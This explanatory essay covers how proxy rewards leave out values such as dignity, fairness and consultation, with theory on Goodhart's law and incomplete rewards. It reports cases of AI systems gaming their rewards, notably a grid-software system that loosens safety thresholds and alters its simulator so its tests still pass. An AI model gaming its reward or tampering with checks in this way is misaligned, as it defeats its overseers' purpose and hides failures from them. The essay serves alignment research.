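# How proxy objectives in AI reward design leave out dignity, fairness, identity and status

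## Reward functions, proxies and non-economic values

In reward design, developers decide what an AI system will get credit for. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out behaviour and shifts toward whatever scores well. The score comes from a reward function, a rule that rates outcomes or behaviour and that developers train or build the system to maximize. People usually want many things from a system, and some of them have no price or standard measure. Developers tend to build rewards from what they can count, such as output, cost, clicks or approval. This can easily leave dignity, fairness, identity and status out of the score, and a system built to maximize the score then gains nothing by protecting them.

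*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard form of a reward function. At each time step, the function takes in the current state, the action and the next state, and returns one number, R(s, a, s′). The sum of these numbers over a whole episode, such as one drive, is the return. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state, and its score is its average return. These scores rank all possible policies in a single order from worst to best, and training is a search for policies near the top. The reward can respond only to features, the properties of a situation that it takes as input, so two drives that match on every feature get the same return even if they differ in other ways.

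### Why designers optimize a proxy

The true objective is what the people concerned want, all things considered, whether or not anyone can write it down. A proxy objective, or proxy, is the measurable objective that a system optimizes instead. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) gives the example of a robot whose designer wants it to move a mug to a new spot within a certain time, without damaging the mug or anything around it. The robot's reward function might give points for keeping its distance from other objects and subtract points for slowness or a wrong final position. This is a reasonable attempt, but it doesn't penalize spilling the coffee in the mug.

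Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call a reward misspecified whenever it fails to rank outputs in the same order as the true objective. A proxy that doubled every true score would do no harm, because the order would stay the same. It is harder to decide whose ranking should count. Rudner and Toner measure the proxy against the designer's wishes, but other people have a stake too. For a self-driving car, Knox and colleagues list passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, nearby residents and regulators, among others, and they expect the weight of each group's interests to vary by vehicle or region.

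Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) write in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that designers use a proxy because it is easier to measure or optimize than the true reward. Engineers who want a recommender system to improve its users' well-being cannot readily measure well-being, so they use clicks or watch time. In research on self-driving cars, designers use proxies to make optimization easier. Much of what makes a drive good shows only at the end, so a learning system gets little feedback along the way, and designers add points for behaviour that usually accompanies good driving. Knox and colleagues found this practice in at least 13 of the 19 publications they reviewed, for instance as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane or penalties for changing lanes. Under a lane-change penalty, a car loses points for moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room.

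### Where rewards come from in 2026

The simplest way to create a reward function is to write a formula by hand, usually a weighted sum of features. The researchers behind eight driving publications all told Knox and colleagues that they had designed theirs by trial and error. They wrote a formula, trained a system on it, looked at what the system did, and kept adjusting the weights or terms until the behaviour was satisfactory. Designers who work this way discover a missing term only if they happen to notice the damage.

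Nobody has a usable formula for rewarding tasks such as writing or giving advice, so developers use preference data, which are records of people, or AI graders, choosing between outputs. They use these records to train a reward model, a network that predicts which output people would prefer, and its prediction supplies the reward. The usual statistical form, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each output a single score r and makes the chance that a person picks A over B depend only on the difference: P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). When people make the choices, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) observe in *Specification gaming* that the method is attractive because people often find it easier to judge whether a result is good than to specify it in advance. But Wang and colleagues stress that it reduces varied, context-dependent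 values to one number, which a system can also raise with whatever tended to please the raters, such as an authoritative tone or neat formatting.

AI graders that apply written principles put some of the content back into words. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) distinguishes a constitution, a list of principles that applies to every request, from a rubric, a list of criteria for one request or one domain. A grader scores the response on each criterion, and the reward can be a weighted sum, r(x, y) = Σ w_k · s(c_k, x, y), where x is the request, y the response, c_k a criterion, s the grader's score on it and w_k its weight. Anyone can read such a list, which is an advantage over a reward model. But a concern that nobody wrote a criterion for has no term in the formula, so it affects the reward only if a broadly worded criterion, such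 as harmlessness, happens to lead the grader to consider it.

In mathematics and programming, developers can check answers automatically by comparing them with a known solution or running code against tests. These checks determine whether an answer is correct, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that developers still have to decide what else to reward, such as style, consistency or the length of the reasoning, and how much.

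Preference-based reward models apply almost anywhere but can be opaque, while automatic checks are reliable but need an outcome that a program can verify. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes several recent attempts to combine them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes using rule-based checks and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify, with length penalties to set how long the model reasons. For other tasks, DeepSeek replaced the conventional reward model, which produces a single learned score, with rubrics. The model under training graded its own answers against them, learning to grade as it learned to write. By DeepSeek's own assessment, this method needs only a small set of human annotations and makes the scoring highly robust. It also gives people fewer chances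 to notice that a rubric is missing something.

### Omitted, misweighted and mismeasured values

Suppose a care home uses an AI scheduler to draw up its weekly roster and rewards it for the number of staff hours it fills per dollar of wages. The managers know this measure is crude, so they add a small penalty for every rest of less than eleven hours between shifts and, because they want contented staff, a penalty for every resignation. It does not occur to them that the staff also care about being consulted before their shifts change.

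People value being consulted, but the proxy omits it. Suppose two rosters have the same hours, wages, rests and resignations, but staff helped to settle one and the other was posted without warning. Both get the same score. Changing the weights cannot separate them, because no term represents consultation, and if consultation takes even a few paid minutes, the roster posted without warning scores higher. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes the general pattern. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment is in effect indifferent to the rest, and a system may then disrupt the rest for even a tiny advantage. Consultation might raise the score indirectly by reducing resignations, but the proxy would then favour it only as far as it keeps people from leaving.

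Rest time is a misweighted value, one that the proxy includes but counts too much or too little. Suppose roster A fills 4.0 hours per $100 and includes two short rests, while roster B fills 4.1 hours and includes eight. With a penalty of 0.01 per short rest, A scores 3.98 and B scores 4.02, so the scheduler picks B. With a penalty of 0.05, the scores are 3.90 and 3.70, so it picks A. The choice switches at a penalty of about 0.017, and the managers can't learn from the formula whether their staff would want a penalty above or below that.

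Published rewards for self-driving cars contain errors of this sort on a much larger scale. Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Of the nine reward functions for which they could estimate both scores, seven ranked the crash higher. They then worked out how often a car could crash before each formula would score driving below not driving. By their rough estimate, none of the nine demanded safer driving than that of a legally drunk American of 16 or 17. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world standards do not apply.)

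Staff satisfaction in the care home is a mismeasured value because the proxy, resignations, tracks it badly. Some contented staff resign because a partner has found work in another city, and some miserable staff stay because they need the wage. A heavier penalty on resignations can make matters worse. If the scheduler can predict from its data who is least able to leave, the best-scoring roster gives those people the worst shifts.

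So the managers need a different repair for each fault. They need to change the weight on rest time, find a better indicator of satisfaction, perhaps an anonymous survey, and add a separate term for consultation. The boundaries between these faults depend on how finely one divides up what people care about. Someone who regards being consulted as part of satisfaction could call it mismeasured rather than omitted, and a good survey might pick some of it up.

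Pan and colleagues classify faulty proxies similarly, and they use "misweighting" in the same sense. They call it an ontological error when the proxy captures the same concept through different quantities, such as average vehicle speed instead of commute time. They call it an error of scope when the proxy measures too small a domain, as when a city monitors only its highways and pushes congestion onto local streets. They have no separate category for omission. They classify a simulated pandemic policy whose reward ignored political cost as an ontological error, although that reward contained no proxy for political cost. A separate name is useful for concerns that nobody tried to measure.

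### Gaming a score and sacrificing what it leaves out

Specification gaming is scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Krakovna and colleagues report a case in which researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Sometimes the fault lies in the software around the score. Pan and colleagues rewarded agents in an Atari game for keeping a plane alive while shooting as little as possible, and some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation continued. The care-home scheduler would be gaming its reward if it assigned shifts to people on leave because the software counted any shift with a name against it as filled.

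Skipping consultation differs from gaming the reward, because the shifts really are staffed at the reported cost and the formula works as the managers intended. Amodei and colleagues illustrate the difference with a cleaning robot. If the robot covers a mess with something it cannot see through, it has gamed its reward. If it knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster, the room does get clean, but the robot has sacrificed something the score left out. They call the broken vase a negative side effect. Other writers use "reward hacking" for both cases, which hides a practical difference.

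Crude gaming is usually easy to notice. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the published driving rewards, and they suspect that trial and error had already removed them. Rudner and Toner expect simple exploits to surface well before deployment, and worry more about slow, subtle errors that show only at scale or after a long time. For example, a roster full of people on leave fails on its first day, but one that management never discussed with anyone can run for years with excellent figures. The survival of omitted values depends partly on optimization pressure, meaning how hard and how far the system searches for a higher score. A theorem on incomplete objectives gives conditions under which the losses end up larger than the gains.

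### What "non-economic" means

A non-economic value is a concern that market prices and measures of output, cost and consumption do not capture. It may still have economic effects. A care home known for high-handed management may have to pay more to recruit, for example. An economist could also estimate what consultation is worth to the home's staff by asking how much pay they would give up for a say in their hours, but the reward for the home's AI scheduler would still contain only the total wage bill.

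Non-economic values can be measurable. A manager could easily count how many people she had asked, for example. Omitted values can also be economic. In Pan and colleagues' simulation of a patient with type 1 diabetes, the reward for the insulin controller covered the patient's health but left out the economic cost of the treatment.

Some critics think the trouble starts earlier, when researchers turn values into preferences. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% neither define nor describe values, 82% let preferences stand in for them and 90% treat values as measurable. They built the sample from citations to four well-known works, most of them about training on human feedback, which tilts it toward preferences. The annotators also agreed less often on whether a paper defines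 values (75% of the time) than on whether it treats them as measurable (89%). Preferences do capture more than prices, though. A person choosing between two rosters can pick the one that treats people decently, provided the comparison lets her see the difference.

Staff may want a say in their shifts for reasons of dignity, fairness, identity or status. Dignity is the equal standing of every person, which makes it wrong to treat anyone merely as a means or a number. Fairness is distributive when it concerns who gets what, such as who works at Christmas, and procedural when it concerns how the decision is made, such as whether staff could object. Identity is a person's sense of who they are, with the norms of conduct that go with it. For example, a nurse may believe that a good nurse does not walk out in the middle of a handover. Status is a person's rank in the esteem of others. It is relative,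 so first choice of shifts would no longer mark seniority if everyone had it.

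## What optimization does to a value the reward leaves out

The care-home scheduler raises its score slightly by skipping consultation. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this kind of trade mathematically to work out when a reward that covers only part of what people want will eventually leave them worse off than they were at the start.

### A model of an incomplete reward

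The model describes a state of the world as a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), each measuring one attribute that people care about. People's true objective is a utility function U(s), which increases whenever any attribute increases. Resources are limited, so some combinations of attributes are impossible. Every attribute uses resources, so lowering one always frees some for the others. Each attribute i has a minimum value, b_i.

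The designer gives the system a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes, and the rest are omitted values. The proxy increases with each attribute it covers. The system changes the world step by step, and its score approaches the highest level that resources allow, or grows without limit if there is no highest level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the system searches.

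Their first theorem is that if the system settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor in that state. Suppose the system settled while one omitted attribute, say consultation, was still above its floor. Cutting consultation slightly would free some resources, which the system could spend on an attribute that the proxy covers. This would raise the score, because the proxy does not depend on consultation. But the system settles only when it has reached the highest possible score, so it cannot have settled there. The argument holds however small the gain in score is and however much people mind the loss.

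Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and point out that the final state may not be bad. If the floors are high, people may lose little.

### A recommender system in numbers

Their example is a system that ranks content for users. People care about four attributes: ad revenue (A), engagement quality (B), diversity of content (C) and community well-being (D). Utility is the sum A + B + C + D. The squares of the four numbers can total at most 100, which represents the limits of users' attention and screen space. Because of the squares, each further point of an attribute uses up more of the 100 than the last. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers settle for A + B as a proxy.

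Suppose every floor is 0 and the system starts from a chronological ranking, with little revenue but plenty of diversity and well-being. The numbers below show one path it could take.

| A | B | C | D | Proxy (A + B) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6.71 | 6.71 | 4 | 17.4 |
| 3 | 4 | 6.12 | 6.12 | 7 | 19.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.74 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
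| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimization helps people at first, because A and B start low and raising either one takes few resources at that level. Utility peaks at 20, the most that the constraint allows, and then falls while the proxy keeps rising. The last step has the worst trade-off, adding only 0.14 to the proxy while eliminating the remaining diversity and well-being. Choosing a different pair of attributes for the proxy would not help, since Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that every pair eventually left utility below its starting level. The numbers are invented, and only field evidence can show whether real recommenders behave this way.

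### When the loss has no limit

The floors of 0 limit the damage in this example, since utility cannot end below 14.1. The second theorem gives the condition under which lower floors allow losses of any size. Ignoring the floors, the set of states that resources allow and that give people at least utility u must be compact for every u. Here, compact means that the set includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, moving the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable. When this condition holds, for every u and every incomplete proxy of the kind described, a low enough floor under any one omitted attribute guarantees that optimization will eventually take utility down to u or below.

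In the proof, compactness guarantees that one of the acceptable states, those with utility of at least u, has the highest proxy score. From that state, the system can lower an attribute the proxy omits and spend the freed resources on one it includes, which gives a higher score than any acceptable state has. A system that keeps raising its proxy score must eventually pass the highest acceptable score, and every state above that score is unacceptable.

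A smaller example shows how fast the losses can grow. Suppose people care only about revenue A and community well-being D, so utility is A + D. The proxy is A, and A² + D can be at most 100. D can be negative because a community can turn hostile. If D cannot fall below 0, the system ends with A = 10 and utility is 10. If D can fall to −300, A reaches 20 and utility is −280. If D can fall to −2,400, A reaches 50 and utility is −2,350.

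If the constraint is instead A + D ≤ 100, giving up a point of well-being adds exactly one point of revenue, and utility stays at 100 however far the system goes. The acceptable states extend to infinity along this trade, so the set is not compact and the theorem does not apply. Whether it applies therefore depends on whether trades between values get worse the further they go. Someone who believes that enough ad revenue makes up for any amount of hostility, at a fixed rate, has no reason to worry about leaving well-being out of the reward. Few people think about dignity that way, although some would deny that dignity is a separate quantity that one can raise or lower on its own.

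### When omission does little harm

Many omitted values don't compete with the proxy for resources, although the model assumes that they all do. If the care-home scheduler sends staff their rosters by text message, a polite message uses the same resources as a curt one, and the tone doesn't affect the reward. Optimization therefore doesn't protect politeness or push against it.

Some values that the reward leaves out also raise the proxy score. Suppose each of the first two hours of staff consultation per month prevents three hours of unfilled shifts caused by last-minute absences, and further hours prevent none. A scheduler that learns this will provide two hours. If the staff wanted six, they get four fewer than they wanted, but they still do much better than the first theorem would suggest. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that reducing any attribute always frees resources.

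Floors matter too, and people can sometimes raise them by law or contract. In the four-attribute example, if a rule keeps diversity and well-being from falling below 4, the system ends at (5.83, 5.83, 4, 4). Utility rises from 17.4 to 19.7, although the proxy still depends only on A and B. Any floor from about 1.9 up to the starting level leaves people better off than they were at the start. This is one reason to set a hard minimum for a value even when people can't agree on its weight.

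Giving a value even a rough weight can also prevent much of the harm caused by leaving it out. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) distinguishes subset proxies, which lack some attributes, from tradeoff proxies, which include every attribute but weight some of them wrongly. If the recommender's proxy gave diversity and well-being half their proper weight, the system would end at (6.32, 6.32, 3.16, 3.16), with a utility of 19.0. Even at 28% of the proper weight, people would be no worse off than at the start. Wrong weights do less harm in this example than they might elsewhere, because its constraint makes each further gain in one attribute require a larger sacrifice in the others. Still, the example suggests that designers should include a neglected value before they debate its exact weight.

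### Goodhart's law and heavy tails

The rise and fall of utility in the recommender example illustrates Goodhart's law, which began as a remark by the economist Charles Goodhart about monetary policy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized the wording "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Taken literally, this is too strong, since people use some measures as targets without ruining them. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out conditions under which the law holds.

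They write the measure M as the true goal G plus an error ξ (M = G + ξ). To represent optimization, they imagine a large pool of candidates, such as possible algorithms, and keep only the fraction with the highest M, with stronger optimization pressure meaning a smaller fraction. A candidate can reach the top because its G is high or because its error is, and under strong selection the outcome depends on which of the two produces extreme values more often. Extreme values form the tail of a distribution. They almost never occur in a normal distribution, which has a light tail, whereas in a power law, which has a heavy tail, they are uncommon but can be enormous.

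| True goal | Error in the measure | Effect of ever stronger selection on the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, independent of the goal | Keeps rising |
| Bounded | Exponential, independent | Rises, then levels off |
| Bounded | Power law, independent | Rises, then falls back toward the average of the whole pool |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail, independent | Keeps rising, and the measure becomes an excellent guide |
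| No lower limit | Tail heaviest where the goal is worst | Can fall without limit |

When the goal is bounded and the error follows a power law, selection ends up useless because the winners are the candidates whose errors raise their scores the most. Optimization can do unlimited harm only when the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that this can happen even if the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal.

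A high correlation between a measure and the goal gives little protection against heavy tails. Under El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule, if the correlation is 0.9, selection should be no stricter than taking the top 49% of candidates. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and safely taking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule can be far too pessimistic. In an example where the goal also had a heavy tail, the rule's limit was about one candidate in 256, but the damage began only at about one in four million.

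El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a simple recommender whose measure underestimated how addicted users become to what they have already seen. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The algorithm that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the true goal, while the best candidate scored 56,539. They say that this simple example is not compelling evidence about what happens in practice.

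Most of these results assume that the error is independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, stronger selection still raises the goal without limit, even when the two are correlated. But in an example where large errors tend to come with low values of the goal, strong selection drives the goal to its minimum. Surprisingly, the goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. How the error depends on the goal can therefore matter as much as how heavy the error's tail is.

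This matters for omitted values because the error they produce is linked to the goal by construction. In the recommender example, the measure is A + B and the goal is A + B + C + D, so the error is −(C + D). It is largest when diversity and well-being (C + D) are lowest. How large it can get depends on how far they can fall, so the floors in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model limit the error, as light tails do here.

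### Penalties for straying from the original model

Developers who train language models on human feedback usually try to limit such damage with a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's outputs have moved from those of the original model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this penalty can fail when the reward has heavy-tailed errors. A model can very occasionally produce an output that receives far too high a reward, and otherwise behave as before. Its average reward then rises sharply while its divergence stays close to zero, but its users are no better off. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, developers can make utility as high as they like by relaxing the penalty.

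Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model and 16,000 outputs of a chat model with the larger one. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. The high-reward strings were so improbable that a model could not have used them to raise its average reward without diverging far from its original behavior. They take this as a sign that the errors are light-tailed too, but concede that errors in practice are probably not independent of utility.

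They acknowledge one exception, which they consider unusual: utility and error could both have heavy tails that cancel out in the reward. An omitted value can produce this pattern. If community well-being can fall very far, true utility and error both have its heavy tail, but a reward that does not depend on well-being does not. So a reward distribution without heavy tails is weak evidence that nothing important is missing.

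Drawing on the work on tails, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that harmful optimization is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because errors can grow along any of the many dimensions that a proxy leaves unconstrained. Since nobody can predict when optimization will become harmful, they call for a limit on how far developers optimize. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more cautious. It accepts that a proxy needs testing under the pressure it will face, but denies that every proxy becomes harmful or that more optimization always makes things worse. Maier and colleagues' argument is most convincing for omitted values that compete with the proxy for resources, and weaker for errors that scatter at random around the goal, where optimization can mathematically stay useful indefinitely.

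### How much information a safe proxy needs

If designers cannot write down everything people want, they might still hope to write down enough. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy put a lower bound on how much is enough. They study rewards that score only outcomes, which they call consequentialist, and a highly capable system that knows its environment and picks whatever policy maximizes its reward.

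Marklund and colleagues compare this system with two ignorant ones. The first acts without any information about its surroundings or what people want, and is useless but harmless, like a robot with an untrained network that falls over and lies there. The second is highly capable but pursues an arbitrary goal, and it may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold V†, set somewhere between the values these two systems produce.

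Their bound is the product of two factors:

bits needed ≥ (1 / p) × KL(V†, v)

Here p is the chance that a capable system could bring about the easiest outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments. v is roughly the value that comes from capably pursuing an arbitrary goal, plus an allowance for the spread of that value. KL is the divergence between two weighted coins, one landing heads with probability V† and the other with probability v. It grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. The factor 1/p appears because that outcome may be unreachable, so the designer has to specify roughly 1/p alternatives.

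Marklund and colleagues consider an AI system that maintains a company's software. They suppose that specifying one outcome takes terabytes and that the contingency plan needs millions or billions of outcomes. No designer could supply that much information. But the result depends heavily on the inputs. With V† at 0.5, v at 0.001 and p at one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is smaller than many phone photographs. Describing one exact outcome may well take terabytes, but picking out any safe outcome takes that much only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare.

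The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. Human values are more regular than that, so a designer who conveys that people hate public humiliation gives information about many outcomes. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to clusters of outcomes with equal value, and argue that the bound stays large if similar outcomes are about equally hard to reach. They leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work.

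In one example, a system runs the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The system loosens the thresholds, which cuts the number of outages, and then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The designer could patch this fault after finding it, but could not list every other fault beforehand.

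Less capable systems can do better with the same reward. Marklund and colleagues prove what they call Goldilocks' Law: for any budget of information above zero, some proxy within the budget, combined with some level of optimization pressure, beats the harmless but useless baseline. The law requires only that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others, so that a little information can help choose among them. Likewise, in the recommender example, stopping at (5, 5, 5, 5) gives people the full benefit of a proxy that would harm them if optimized further. But the theorem does not identify the right level of pressure, and a designer who looks only at the proxy cannot tell when the benefit to people has peaked.

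### Updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main remedy is to let people change the proxy as the world changes. At regular intervals, a person looks at the state of the world and either gives the system a new proxy, keeps the old one, or switches the system off.

This doesn't help against the worst possible system, which could destroy an omitted value for a negligible gain in the proxy before anyone reacted. The best guarantee in that case comes from switching the system off immediately. So they also assume that the system is efficient, meaning it sacrifices omitted values only as far as it needs the resources.

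The person then chooses attributes by their sensitivity, which is the gain in utility from giving an attribute a little more of the scarce resource. In the recommender example, an attribute with value x has sensitivity 1/(2x). At the start, this is 0.5 for ad revenue, 0.17 for engagement quality and 0.07 for each of the other two. If the proxy covers the J most sensitive attributes, any efficient step that raises the proxy also raises utility, as long as the system stays close enough to where it started. A + B is therefore the right proxy at first. At (5, 5, 5, 5), every sensitivity is 0.1, so the guarantee no longer holds and the person should switch the system off.

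The remedy works only if the system changes the world slowly compared with how fast people respond and does not interfere with their ability to change the proxy. It also requires the person to know the current level of all L attributes and how much each one matters now. In the model, the designer leaves attributes out because the proxy can't hold them all, and she knows which ones are missing. The care-home managers never thought of consultation, so they would never swap it in.

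### Penalizing impact

The other remedy is to stop the system from affecting whatever the proxy omits. If the omitted attributes stay constant, every gain in the proxy is also a gain in utility. In the recommender example, holding diversity and well-being at 6.71 lets the system reach (2.24, 2.24, 6.71, 6.71). This raises people's utility by half a point to 17.9, but they give up the chance of reaching 20.

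In practice, a designer cannot tell a system to hold constant something that nobody has listed, so researchers have tried to limit how much the system changes the world as a whole. One proposal that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite penalizes the system according to how far the world departs from what it would have been if the system had never existed. This penalty needs no list of values, but it also discourages the changes that people wanted, and it protects only what already exists. In a home where managers have always posted rosters without warning, a scheduler that left consultation unchanged would do the same.

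Combining the two remedies gives the strongest guarantee in the model. At each step, the proxy covers only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the system leaves the others alone. In the recommender example, the first step trades diversity for ad revenue and brings utility to 19.3. The second trades well-being for engagement quality and brings it to 19.98. Further steps converge on 20. The designer needs a system that can leave the other attributes untouched and up-to-date knowledge of every sensitivity.

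Marklund and colleagues also recommend updating the reward, since their bound applies only to rewards fixed in advance. They suggest that people give feedback as they watch the system act, that the system learn what people want from its surroundings, and that it ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Asking may help least with values the reward leaves out. The care-home scheduler can score a roster posted without warning as confidently as any other, so uncertainty would not prompt it to ask.

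## Why some values are hard to write as a reward term

Suppose the care-home managers learn that their staff want a say in their shifts, and decide to add a term for consultation to the scheduler's reward. They have to define consultation for every situation the scheduler might meet. They may find that staff care less about having a meeting than about whether the manager running it wants to hear them. They also have to decide how many staffed hours a given amount of consultation is worth, and some of them may doubt that such a rate exists. And once consultation earns points, people may come to think managers do it for the points. Each of these difficulties has become an argument about the limits of reward functions, and each argument has a serious reply.

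### Gaps in contracts and rewards

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to a contract. Both set out what an agent, someone who acts on another's behalf, will gain from each action. A complete contract would do this for every action in every possible state of the world, and would perfectly align the agent's incentives with the aims of the person who hired her.

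Their argument begins with the claim that people can hardly ever write a complete contract. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but neither side means it to hold if a hurricane wipes out the crop or the peas are rotten. The parties may fail to foresee such an event, or decide that drafting a clause for it would cost more than it is worth. They may leave out a fact that no court could verify. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose because they expect to renegotiate or to let a judge fill it later with better information. Reward designers leave things out for similar reasons. The care-home managers did not think of consultation, and if they had, they would have struggled to describe sincere consultation in terms that a program could check.

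Incomplete contracts usually work anyway. Amodei and colleagues imagined a robot that earns points for carrying boxes across a room and ignores a vase that later appears in its path. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield replaced the robot with a human mover. Her contract pays by the box and doesn't mention vases, but she walks around the vase. If she broke it, her employer might charge her for it or fire her, other people might think less of her, and she might feel ashamed. In effect, law and custom add a term to her contract. A robot with only its reward function has no such term, so nothing supplies what the designers left out.

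Designers can't just write the missing terms down, because the terms change with the setting. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, the mover should probably let the vase break. If the patients hold the vase sacred and believe that breaking it will harm their recovery, perhaps she shouldn't. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want systems that can predict what a community would condemn, whatever its norms are, and count the predicted condemnation as a loss.

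The best reply is that machines have since learned much of this. A current model can easily explain why nurses resent a roster posted without warning. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note that language models seem to learn from human text how people use words such as "helpful" or "honest", and may approximate the meaning of many such concepts. However, they thought the models of the time were still unreliable on subtle moral questions.

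But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield ask for more than knowledge of what people would blame. The human mover knows that people would blame her, and she cares about it. A scheduler could predict the staff's anger perfectly and still get no reward for avoiding it, because its reward counts only hours and wages. Community norms can also be bad. In a nursing home where everyone expects nurses not to complain, the implied term would favour the managers.

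Contract theory also suggests a simpler remedy. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite economic models of jobs in which an employer can measure only some tasks. In these models, the employer may do better to weaken the incentive on the measurable tasks, because a strong one draws effort away from the rest. The care home could, for instance, stop giving the scheduler points for savings beyond a certain level. The home would lose some savings, but past that level the scheduler would earn no extra points by skipping consultation.

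### Values that depend on history or motive

A standard reward function scores each step only on the situation at that step. Suppose a manager promised a nurse in October that she could have Christmas Day off. In December, the scheduler must choose between her and a colleague with the same wage, hours and qualifications. If nothing in the current state records the promise, both rosters get the same score, even though one breaks it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite promises as an example of a preference that extends over time. Another is narrative coherence, roughly the wish for the parts of a life to make sense together.

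The usual way to make a reward depend on past events is to include them in the state. Managers using a nurse-scheduling system can add a field that equals 1 if someone has promised a nurse a particular day off, and subtract ten points if the system schedules her to work that day. They could even define the state as everything that has happened so far. Mathematically, the reward could then capture any value that depends on recorded events.

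Designers face a dilemma over how much of the past to include in the state. If they include only selected facts, they have to know which facts matter, and they will miss any value they haven't thought of. If they include everything, they can't learn the reward from people's behaviour, because too many rewards fit it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. Her purchases are equally consistent with a simple preference for apples and with placing the highest value on exactly that sequence and none on any other.

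Reward machines are a compromise that tracks a few stages and bases the reward on the current one. For a promise, the stages might be "none made", "outstanding", "kept" and "broken", with a penalty for reaching "broken". According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, researchers can give such representations enough structure for systems to learn them from human behaviour. However, someone still has to suspect that promises matter before looking for those stages.

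Motives are harder to record than events. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that someone who puts her career before her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. Likewise, two care-home managers could hold identical meetings about the roster, one because she wants to hear the staff's views and the other because she wants their signatures on an attendance sheet. A reward based on visible behaviour would give both meetings the same score.

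A designer can also include motive in the state that the reward function evaluates, but then needs an indicator of motive, and sincerity becomes mismeasured instead of omitted. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this might serve as an indicator of an AI system's motives. Edelman and colleagues suggest research into using formal theories of moral reasoning to supervise it. Such supervision would also reward a system that learned to write good reasons without acting on them.

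How much this matters depends on what the staff want. A scheduler can give them influence over their shifts, whatever its objective. But if they want their manager's respect, adding a term to the scheduler's reward can at most give the manager time to show it.

### Values without a common scale

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better, yet deny that they are equally good. If they were exactly equal, an extra $100 a year in the second country would tip the balance, and for many people it would not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap, and they cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete in this way.

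A reward function cannot leave two options unranked. It gives each option a number, so either one scores higher or they tie. If one scores higher, a system that maximizes the reward will reliably push toward it, even if the person has not decided that it is better. An AI adviser with such a reward might, for example, steer people into particular careers because those careers scored higher.

Decision theorists have a powerful reply. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy four conditions chooses as if maximizing the expected value of a single utility function:

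- Completeness: for any two options, including gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
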